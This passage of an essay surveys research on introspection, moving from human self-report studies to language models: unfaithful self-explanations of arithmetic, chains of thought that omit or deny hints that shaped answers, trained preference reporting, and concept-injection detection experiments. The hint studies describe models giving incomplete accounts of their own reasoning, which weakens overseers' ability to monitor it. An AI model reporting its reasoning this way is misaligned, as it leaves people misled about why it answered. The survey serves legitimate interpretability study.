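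Morris also explains why simply asking people to look inward doesn't work. Mental events can be over in a tenth of a second, and they are fainter than sights and sounds. People have to observe them while doing something else, and easily slip into explaining what they think must have happened. These difficulties are a good reason not to treat the errors of untrained people as proof that nobody could do better. They also give Morris an easy defence if a training programme fails, because he could say it was too short or taught the wrong skill.

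Morris suggests a test whose results would be harder to explain away. People come to like things they have seen repeatedly, but usually deny that familiarity has influenced them. The effect disappears if they see all the repetitions of one item in a row, which few people would guess. An experimenter could teach participants to meditate without mentioning these effects, then ask what had influenced their preferences. If participants correctly reported that familiarity influenced them when the repetitions were spread out but not when they came in a row, and observers with the same training could not, better guesswork would be unlikely to explain the difference. When Morris proposed this test, hardly anyone had tested his hypothesis directly.

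### Trusting one's own introspection

Even people who learn about these errors often assume that they are exceptions. The psychologist Emily Pronin traces this to differences in how people judge themselves and others. In *Valuing Thoughts, Ignoring Behavior* (2007), Pronin and Matthew Kugler found that people relied more on their thoughts and motives than on their behaviour when judging whether they themselves were biased, but not when judging someone else. This difference persisted even when observers could learn what the other person had been thinking, so it was not only a matter of access. Participants also said that they should rely on introspection to assess their own bias, but that their peers should not.

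Suppose a shopper reads about the stocking experiment. She thinks back to her last purchase, finds no sign that position influenced her and concludes that it didn't. But she would have found no sign even if it had, so her search gives her no evidence either way. When another shopper says the same about himself, she can easily see that he might be wrong.

Pronin and Kugler also found that people stopped claiming to be less biased than others after learning how much unconscious processes affect judgement. This result is more encouraging than that of the card trick, perhaps because the participants learned a general reason to distrust introspection, not just one example of its failure. Still, admitting that they are as biased as everyone else doesn't show people which of their judgements are biased.

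### Reports of current experience

In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make large mistakes about their current experience, even when they are calm and have time to reflect. His skepticism goes further than that of Nisbett and Wilson, who trusted people's reports of their current sensations.

Schwitzgebel notes that many people believe they see most of the scene before them clearly. They can check this by staring straight ahead and slowly moving a playing card in from the side. Most are surprised by how close to the centre the card has to be before they can identify it. He also points out that careful people disagree about whether thinking has a feel of its own, beyond the words and images that go with it. If their minds are broadly alike, some of them must be wrong about something that happens to them all day.

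People who disagree might really have different experiences. The playing card demonstration shows that people are wrong about how much detail they can make out, but they may still be right about how things look to them. No one can settle the matter by comparing a person's report with the experience itself.

The best reply to Schwitzgebel is that some introspective reports have passed an independent test. For example, people could tell which of three coloured dots they remembered best on a particular occasion. Perlmutter, Firestone and Phillips, in *Introspecting visual biases*, report that people can also introspect on three biases in their own vision and visual memory, including a tendency to see too few items in a crowded display. Psychologists had widely assumed that people could not do this.

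These results rule out a general dismissal of introspection, but they don't settle Schwitzgebel's hardest cases. Researchers can check a report of how many dots are in a display by counting them. They have no similar check for a report of what it feels like to think, so they can't yet tell whether someone who is good at the first kind of report is also good at the second.

### Which explanations can be true together

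Several of these explanations could apply to the driver who forgot the directions. He lacked correction because he had rarely noticed his earlier lapses, so he started with too high an opinion of his memory. The directions were easy to follow as he heard them, and he took this ease as a sign that he would remember them, relying on the kind of cue Koriat describes. On the road, steering took the attention he needed to check what he still knew. Pronin's finding helps to explain why he might blame the traffic and trust his memory again next time.

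Koriat's and Carruthers's views are also easy to reconcile, since a feeling of ease is the sort of evidence Carruthers thinks people use to interpret themselves. Morris could accept that attention is scarce, and would add only that people can learn to direct some of it to their own thoughts.

Carruthers and Chater hold incompatible views of what people are interpreting. Carruthers thinks a woman may have decided to leave her job and be mistaken about that decision, while Chater thinks there is no hidden decision for her to be mistaken about. Chater also disagrees with Morris, because in Chater's view attention can't reveal a motive that didn't exist until someone asked about it. Chater and Morris could still agree that people might learn to notice a passing feeling of familiarity, which isn't a stored belief or desire.

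Carruthers and Morris disagree about whether attention can ever reveal a decision directly. The renters' reports don't settle this, because the renters may have silently put their reasons into words and remembered the words. An experimenter could make this silent speech harder by having people repeat a nonsense word aloud while they choose. If they were still more accurate than observers about how much each factor influenced their choices, Carruthers would have to show that images or feelings had given them the information instead.

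## Language models explaining how they reached an answer

Psychologists can't directly observe how a renter weighed an apartment's size against its kitchen, so they infer it from her choices. Researchers can record every activation in a language model while it answers a question, then change some of them and ask again. This sometimes lets them compare the model's explanation of an answer with the computation that produced it.

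Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made one such comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9, but they found that the network had used a different method.

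### Two paths to 95

The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other found its last digit. The table gives the researchers' labels for the main steps, slightly simplified.

| Path | One number | Both numbers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Add something near 57 | Add something near 36 to something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | Add something ending in 9 | Add something ending in 6 to something ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

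Neither result is enough on its own, because a sum near 92 could be 90 or 96, and many numbers end in 5. Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate only needs to be within 4 of the true sum for the last digit to correct it. An estimate of 89 would be too low, because it is closer to 85 than to 95.

In school arithmetic, the carried 1 makes the tens digit 9 instead of 8. Neither of these paths carries a 1. The size estimate settles the tens digit instead, because 85 is too far from 92. The model's explanation was still partly right, because the model did use a memorised fact about adding 6 and 9, as many people do.

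### How researchers traced the paths

The units of a language model are hard to interpret because each typically does several unrelated jobs. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a replacement model, a technique from their companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. It imitates part of the original network with 30 million simpler units called features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a sum that ends in 5. To interpret the features involved in addition, the researchers entered all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active.

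They then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand. The resulting diagram shows the steps in the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its output changes as they would expect from the diagram.

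The researchers tested the feature for adding 6 and 9 in a list of scientific references, where it was also active. The model was about to write the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which was 1995 (1959 + 36). When they replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature helps produce the last digit and isn't just active at the same time.

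The researchers also traced the 95 that the model wrote in the conversation where it explained itself, and found the same features as for the bare sum. They checked this because the model might have carried the 1 in that conversation even if it used another method for the bare sum.

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases for the paper. Even in those cases, the diagrams show only a small fraction of what the model does. The replacement model doesn't match the original exactly, so the researchers add correction terms that they can't interpret. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. The evidence that these two paths helped to produce 95 is therefore stronger than the evidence that nothing like carrying happened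 anywhere in the network.

### Why the explanation resembles a textbook

Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to add in one way and to explain addition in another. It learned to explain addition from human writing, in which people describing a sum like this usually mention carrying. Its method of adding developed as training adjusted the network to make better predictions. Training did not require that method to resemble the one taught in schools, or to be one the model could describe.

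This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their choices with theories they share with those around them. The explanation also fails the observer test as evidence of privileged access, because anyone who learned addition at school could have written it without knowing anything about the model. This one sum shows that a correct answer and a sensible explanation can come from different processes, but not how often models explain themselves wrongly.

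### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

The model wrote about carrying only after it had answered, too late to affect the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model can use what it has written, so we might expect it to be a more accurate account of how the model reached its answer. To test this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

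As in the stocking experiment, the researchers know about an influence that the explanation may omit. They can also ask a model the same question with and without the hint, which the experimenters in the store could not do with a shopper. Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 20 of 100 questions and mentions the hint in five of them. Its acknowledgement rate is 5/20, or 25%. The other 80 questions don't count, because the hint made no visible difference.

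*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how these tests developed. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models were influenced by features of the prompt that their chains of thought never mentioned, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint had influenced the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

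Chen and colleagues also studied reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for answers that score well. When this training made a model rely more on hints, the model still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so the model could get it without describing how it reached the answer.

Young repeated the test on 12 newer or comparable models from nine families, all of which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions on academic subjects, with six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, released in December 2025. A model's training method and family predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed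 to consistency (35.5%) or invited agreement with a suggested answer (53.9%).

These rates are mostly higher than those from 2025, but that doesn't establish that models have improved. Young did not test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the results also depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that invited agreement, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. Scoring differences could easily explain a 10-point gap between two studies, though they could not alone explain a 50-point gap between two models.

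Young also searched for keywords about the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a short summary that leaves out much of the working. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will often not learn that the hint mattered.

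In earlier tests described in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), some models even wrote that they saw no hint in a question when they had demonstrably used it. The shoppers similarly denied that position had influenced them, but they had probably never noticed the position effect, whereas the hint was in the text the model had just processed.

A model may be able to report an influence on its answer even when it doesn't acknowledge it. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. It was evidently able to mention hints, so its failure to mention the helpful ones must have had some other cause.

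A model's acknowledgement that it used a hint doesn't prove that it introspects either. Anyone can read the hint, and an observer who saw the model switch to the hinted answer could guess why. These tests help people decide how far to rely on a chain of thought, but they can't show whether a model has information about itself that others lack.

### Training models to weigh attributes

To test for such information, researchers need an influence that an outsider can't guess and that doesn't appear in the prompt. Betley and colleagues had trained models to seek or avoid risk and found that the models could report this tendency. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted that method to create such an influence and get more detailed reports. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, random preferences and then asked the models what those preferences were.

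The researchers first invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor chose between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, such as a flat's size and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. Because the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want a small flat with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

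The researchers trained both models on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, without showing the models the weights. They then had the models make 5,000 new choices and estimated the weights behind those choices. The estimated weights closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked.

Finally, the researchers asked the models to imagine being a character facing a choice and to report how heavily they were weighing each attribute, without making the choice. They asked ten times per character, each time in a new conversation, and averaged the answers. The models therefore couldn't infer the weights from their own choices.

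The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared). The reports were far from complete, but common sense can't explain their accuracy. Without the special training, the same models' reports were almost unrelated to the weights, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

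### Better reports after practice

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report weights, using correct reports for 50 of the characters. They tested the models on the other 50, whose weights the models had never seen written down, then swapped the two groups and averaged the results.

They also tested whether the practice helped with weights that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. They wrote new choices for 100 characters, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and estimated the weights that the models used when they had not been trained on those choices. The table shows the correlation between reported and estimated weights.

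| Source of the weights | Model | Before practice | After practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on choices | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Training on choices | GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The model's existing tendencies | GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| The model's existing tendencies | GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.70 |

With practice, the share of variation in the instilled weights that GPT-4o's reports accounted for rose from about 29% to 55%. Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with people, whose correlations have reached about 0.80. The comparison is rough because the human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while a model's figures pool the attributes of all its characters.

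The improvement for the new characters shows that practice did more than help the models recite instilled weights. But the new characters' weights are easier to guess, because a model's existing ideas about what Jean Valjean would want in a cereal come from human writing that an outsider could also draw on. The random weights are therefore better evidence that the models needed more than common sense.

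### Stored knowledge or live observation

Even an accurate report of a random weight may not come from introspection. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the model both to pick small flats for him and to describe him as someone who likes small flats. When the researchers ask about his preferences, the model could then draw on that description without observing how it chooses. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility and write that they did not test whether the models were introspecting.

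A person can also describe herself accurately without introspecting. Someone who has often heard that she is impatient may correctly call herself impatient without noticing any impatience at the time. Using characters makes the problem worse for the models, because a model may store a fact about Macbeth's taste in flats as a fact about Macbeth rather than about itself.

The general difficulty, as Geiping (2026) describes it in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, is that a model can report an internal state accurately even if the report doesn't depend on that state, because a separate part of the network happens to hold matching information. He also classes the work by Plunkett and colleagues as training on behaviour, since an outsider can estimate the weights from the model's choices.

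Geiping instead trains models to answer questions about states that their text doesn't reveal. Some language models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. He asks such a model which expert ranked highest at a certain layer for a certain word, and a researcher with access to the network can check the answer exactly. One of the models has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right about 0.4% of the time. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer such questions without losing other abilities.

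He calls this ability proprioception, after the sense of where one's limbs are, and distinguishes it from introspection. His definition requires that the report change when the internal state changes, even if the visible text stays the same. That would rule out a stored description like the one of Macbeth. The definition allows any route from the state to the report, so a model might meet it by working out each time which expert it must have used.

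### Representations that a model can put into words

The experiments so far compare what a model reports with what it does. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal patterns that such reports come from. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on other Claude models.

Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds a pattern of activations for each word in the model's vocabulary. The pattern is one that makes the model more likely to write that word, either immediately or later on. For each layer ℓ of the network, they calculate:

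J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ stands for the activations at layer ℓ and h_final for those at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ would change h_final. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, because the derivative from a single prompt would reflect both what a pattern generally makes the model write and how the model is using it at that moment. With J_ℓ, they can turn the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words.

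They call the patterns found this way the J-space. In one test, they asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer pattern for the rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby", so the pattern influenced the report and didn't just accompany it.

The lens is designed to find patterns that lead to words, so some connection with reports is unsurprising. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also divided the model's whole representation of a concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the variation, yet swapping it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. Most of what the model represents about a concept seems to have little effect on what it reports.

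### Using information without reporting it

The model can also use information that isn't in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave it text with lines of similar length and asked it to continue. It broke its lines at about the right place, which requires some record of how long they are, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. When they swapped the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the answer changed to 65, but the same swap didn't change where the model broke its lines.

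Gurnee and colleagues found a similar split with a passage in Spanish. After they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. They conclude that reports and flexible reasoning depend on the J-space, while many routine tasks do not. They say they can't predict which tasks will depend on it.

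Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that when researchers removed the most active J-space patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success on problems with several steps fell almost to zero. Gurnee and colleagues found that, with these patterns removed, the model did much better on mathematics problems if it could write out its working. They think the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have held in the J-space. If so, even a chain of thought that leaves out an important influence can be part of how a model reaches its answer.

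### Does this explain the addition case?

The line-length result suggests a reason Claude 3.5 Haiku didn't describe its real method for 36 + 59. If adding two-digit numbers is routine for the model, the size estimate and the last digit may combine without entering the J-space, in which case the model couldn't put them into words. This is an inference from other tasks and newer models, and some evidence from arithmetic complicates it.

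Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The J-space showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers, so arithmetic does not always bypass it. But 21 and 42 are results that the next step needs, and they don't show how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21, which is the kind of question researchers asked about 36 + 59. Nisbett and Wilson made the same distinction in people between the results of a mental process and the process itself.

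The lens may also be poorly suited to this case. It can find only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and "the sum is near 92" has no such entry. In another experiment, swapping the patterns for number words often failed to change the model's answers as expected. Gurnee and colleagues think the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or may represent them there in a form that the lens misses. The first possibility would support this explanation of the addition case, while the second would leave it open.

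Even if Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't put its method into words, that wouldn't explain why it described carrying the 1. It might instead have answered that it didn't know how it had added the numbers. The most likely source of its description is still the human writing from which it learned how people explain addition.

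## Language models asked to detect a planted concept

Researchers had to trace what the network did to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku had wrongly described how it added numbers, and the trace was incomplete. A self-report is easier to check if researchers plant something in a model's activations and then ask the model whether anything is there, because they already know the right answer. Lindsey (2026), who also led the addition study, did this with nine Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first posted in October 2025.

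### How researchers plant a concept

Concept injection starts with a pattern of activations that stands for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey gave a model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations at one layer, just before it began to answer. He did the same with many other words, averaged those activations and subtracted the average from the activations for bread. The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common. It leaves a list of numbers, called a vector, that mostly reflects bread:

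v = a_bread − a_average

He then gave the model a different text and added the vector to its activations at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the model's ordinary activations, h′ for the altered ones and α for the strength of the injection. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. If the activations for bread are (4, 1, 3) and the average is (2, 1, 2), the vector is the difference, (2, 0, 1). Adding it at strength 2 to activations of (5, 3, 0) gives (9, 3, 2). Every later layer then works with the altered numbers, although the prompt is unchanged.

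In the prompt, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. It is then asked whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues while the model writes its answer.

Lindsey counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement matters because a model can also infer an injection from the text it has already written, as an outside reader could. In one answer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, remarked that this was odd and then reversed its answer.

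Whether a model reports an injected concept depends heavily on the layer and strength of the injection. Models usually don't report weak injections. When the injection is strong, the concept dominates the answer. After a strong injection of "dust", the model wrote about a faint speck of dust as if it could see one, and even stronger injections often produced garbled text. The best layer for Claude Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the network.

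### What the Claude models reported

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Opus 4 did about as well, and the other models did worse. None of the nine models claimed to detect a thought in 100 control trials without an injection. A true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% could produce that result by chance, but even 3% is far below 20%. The 20% figure is slightly inflated because it comes from the most successful of the settings Lindsey tried. He ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results don't show how well newer models would do.

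Opus 4.1 often added details, for example that the injected pattern felt overly intense. Lindsey could check only whether the model had detected an injection and named the right concept, and he warns that it may have made up the rest.

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also considered that injecting "bread" might make the model more likely to write about bread, and that claiming to detect a thought would give it a way to do so. So he changed the prompt to let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing. It still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

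Success depended heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining injections, the share of yes answers rose from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. A user who doesn't know that something is wrong is unlikely to ask a more specific question.

### Accepting a word it did not choose

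Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the card trick in which people defended choosing a photograph they had rejected. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind and forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually called the answer an accident.

But when he injected the vector for "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence, before the forced answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. It sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the forced answer, did not have the same effect. The model therefore judged what it had intended partly from its earlier activations, and not only from whether the word suited the sentence.

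Lindsey changed the model's record of its intention to match the outcome, whereas the experimenters in the card trick changed the outcome of a choice. It was reasonable for the model to rely on that record, but its explanation of why bread came to mind was still false. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, which was not the layer where injections worked best in the first experiment, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

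### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

A model's report of a thought about bread implies both that something has changed and that the change concerns bread. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined these claims separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

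| Model | Highest detection rate | Highest naming rate | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

These rates are for the best layers, averaged over several strengths, and exclude incoherent answers. In the worst layers, detection fell to about 4%. The naming rates may be a little too high, because the language model that graded the answers was sometimes too lenient. There were also few control trials. Qwen had no false alarms in 30 trials, but its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%.

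The two models had some tendency to answer yes. At many layers, an injection made Qwen say that a different model had received an injected thought about as often as it said this about itself. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands on 29% of trials and agreed on 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection rates at such layers were higher than this, so the bias can't explain all the correct detections, but it probably explains some.

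When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 guesses). The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the injected concept was. If Qwen had partial access to the concept, we would expect its mistakes to be closer, such as "cake" for bread. Qwen may treat "apple" as a standard example of a word, since it gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to name one. But that would not explain why "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%, because Llama almost never answers "apple" to that request.

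Adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to write about bread, whether or not it has recognised anything. That effect alone may explain why models that had answered yes, and then had to name something, sometimes named the right concept.

Lederman and Mahowald tested this explanation in several ways. In one experiment, they made the model write the concept's name before the question, where it would normally have written "Ok". At the layer where this helped Qwen's naming most, the naming rate rose from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection improved by less at every layer. In another experiment, they stopped the injection before Qwen began its answer. Qwen still detected the injection almost as often, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection had been in the later layers. Correct names also appeared later in the answer than wrong guesses, after about 15 to 43 words, depending on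 the layer, compared with about 12.

These results suggest that the models can detect a change without knowing its content, and then guess what it is. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who know that they prefer a pair of stockings but have to infer the reason. A reader can't tell from the sentence "I detect a thought about apples" that "I detect a thought" may rest on evidence about the model's activations while "about apples" is a default answer. Lindsey also considers detection the more interesting part, since it isn't surprising that a model influenced by a bread vector writes about bread.

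### How one model detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, detects a planted concept. They used features, the simpler units that researchers had also used to trace how a model adds 36 and 59.

Some of these features, which Macar and colleagues call gates, are active by default and push the model towards answering "No". Other features, which they call evidence carriers, are mostly in the layers just after the injection and respond more strongly the larger the injection is. Each of the hundreds of thousands of evidence carriers contributes only a little, but together they suppress the gates. When the gates are weak enough, the model can answer "Yes".

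To test this account, the researchers reset the strongest gates to their normal level during injections, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then copied the gates' activity from trials with an injection into trials without one, and the model claimed to detect a thought up to 25.1% of the time. The gates therefore help cause the model to report a detection. Resetting them had much less effect on naming. When the researchers made the model begin its answer with "yes", resetting the gates lowered the share of trials on which it named the concept from 57.7% to 46.2%.

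This mechanism would explain how a model can detect a planted concept without identifying it. Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these act on many of the same gates. A weakened gate could therefore have the same effect on the answer whether the planted concept was bread or volcanoes. Macar and colleagues also found that the best layers for injecting a concept were different for detection and for naming.

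The researchers also checked whether some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that means "yes". If one such direction explained all the detections, an injection and its opposite couldn't both cause a yes answer. They took pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3% of the pairs, both injections triggered detection.

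### Why detection depends on training

Before the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, Gemma's answers reported a detected thought on 42.3% of control trials and about the same share of injection trials, so they gave no indication of whether a concept had been planted. To find the stage at which this changes, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish versions from every stage of training. Training the model to imitate good answers did not help. False alarms dropped to almost zero while some detections remained only after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better answer in each pair it is shown.

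None of this training involved injected concepts, so the ability to detect them must be a side effect of learning something else. Training on any one type of preference data produced the ability to some extent, so the model probably didn't learn it from a few examples about its own mind.

Training can also hide the ability. Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they removed the pattern of activations behind refusals in Gemma, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In a separate test, they trained a single vector and added it permanently to the network. Detection rose by about 75 percentage points on concepts that had not been used to train the vector, with no false alarms.

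In trials where Qwen and Llama answered no, Lederman and Mahowald also found that the probability of "yes" relative to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers reversed this increase before the answer. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that its network contains no sign of the injection. The models that left hints out of their chains of thought posed a similar problem, because a model's reports also depend on what training has encouraged it to write.

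### Whether the report needs inside information

Singh and colleagues accept that some models detect injections, but deny that detection is enough for introspection. They say introspection requires privileged access and what they call second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own states, such as that its normal processing has been disturbed.

Even the first condition is hard to test, because a model can describe itself well without introspecting. Song, Hu and Mahowald examined this problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They compared open models' answers to questions about language with the probabilities the models assigned to text, which show what a model has learned. If a model's answers about grammar match its own probabilities better than they match another model's, it might have privileged access. But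 the closer match could also arise because similar models give similar answers, and a model is at least as similar to itself as to any other model.

Song, Hu and Mahowald found that a model's own probabilities had no advantage beyond what this similarity would predict. As Lindsey explains, they raise the same objection to the claim that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can. Their result is evidence against privileged access to knowledge of language in the models they tested, some of them fairly small, but it doesn't rule out access to other states.

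Singh and colleagues found a similar weakness in two experiments by other researchers. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences about actions, some of them unethical. The researchers sorted the sentences into two groups by the model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples and asked it to label the rest. It did well, but perhaps only by noticing that one group contained the unethical actions. When Singh and colleagues based the groups on an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to ethics, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

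In the other study, by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models had to predict how strongly they held a belief when the prompt contradicted it, for instance with the claim that the capital of France is Rome. Llama 3 70B chose the right one of three possible answers 46% of the time. A simple classifier given only the model's initial representations of words such as "France" and "Rome" was right 50% of the time, so matching the model's accuracy didn't require any information about the conflict inside it.

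Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same whether or not researchers inject a concept. Singh and colleagues agree that it meets the first condition. Macar and colleagues credit Morris and Plunkett with identifying another advantage. A bread vector might make a model write "bread" without recognising anything, but the vector has no obvious connection with the idea of having received an injection.

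### Changing only the prompt

In the original experiment, a model could succeed by detecting that something was unusual, without detecting that anyone had altered its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third kind of trial, called gaslighting. They left the activations alone but began the prompt by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must mention it in every response. If models specifically detect injections, they should not report one in these trials.

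They tested open models because outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations. Given a choice between "injected thought" and "nothing", Gemma 3 27B never chose "injected thought" on ordinary control trials. It chose "injected thought" on 10.9% of trials with an injection and 48.5% of trials with the altered prompt. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B also often reported an injection when only the prompt had been altered.

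This isn't entirely fair to the models. A person who had just read that she couldn't stop thinking about apples might sensibly say that someone had put a thought into her mind, especially if her only other choice was to say that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version of the test that offered "manipulated prompt" as a third answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one of the two wordings they tried.

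| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "manipulated prompt" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Altered the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After an injection, the model answered that the prompt had been altered almost as often as it answered "injected thought". Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, and with the other wording the model performed near chance. But the table shows that the model answered "injected thought" more than twice as often after a real injection as after an altered prompt, so its answers contained some information about which had happened. This difference could be because the injections were more disruptive. On more than half the trials with an altered prompt, the model answered that nothing had happened.

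Their best results came from injections between layers 2 and 8, while Lindsey's came from injections about two thirds of the way through the network. An injection that early may be more like a change to the input, since most of the processing happens after it. They also tried later layers, where the models detected injections less accurately. Still, a model that can't distinguish an early injection from an unusual prompt might be able to distinguish a later injection from one.

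Telling the three kinds of trial apart would not be enough to meet the second condition. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations grow too large. The rule might be very accurate, but like a thermostat, it would only react to a measurement, without making a judgement about the model's own thinking.

They suggest that better evidence would be an internal signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing, not only to one symptom such as large activations. The model should also use the signal elsewhere, for example to express doubt about an answer. They conclude that the current evidence doesn't establish introspection in this strong sense, but doesn't show that models are incapable of it either.

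### The case for a functional definition

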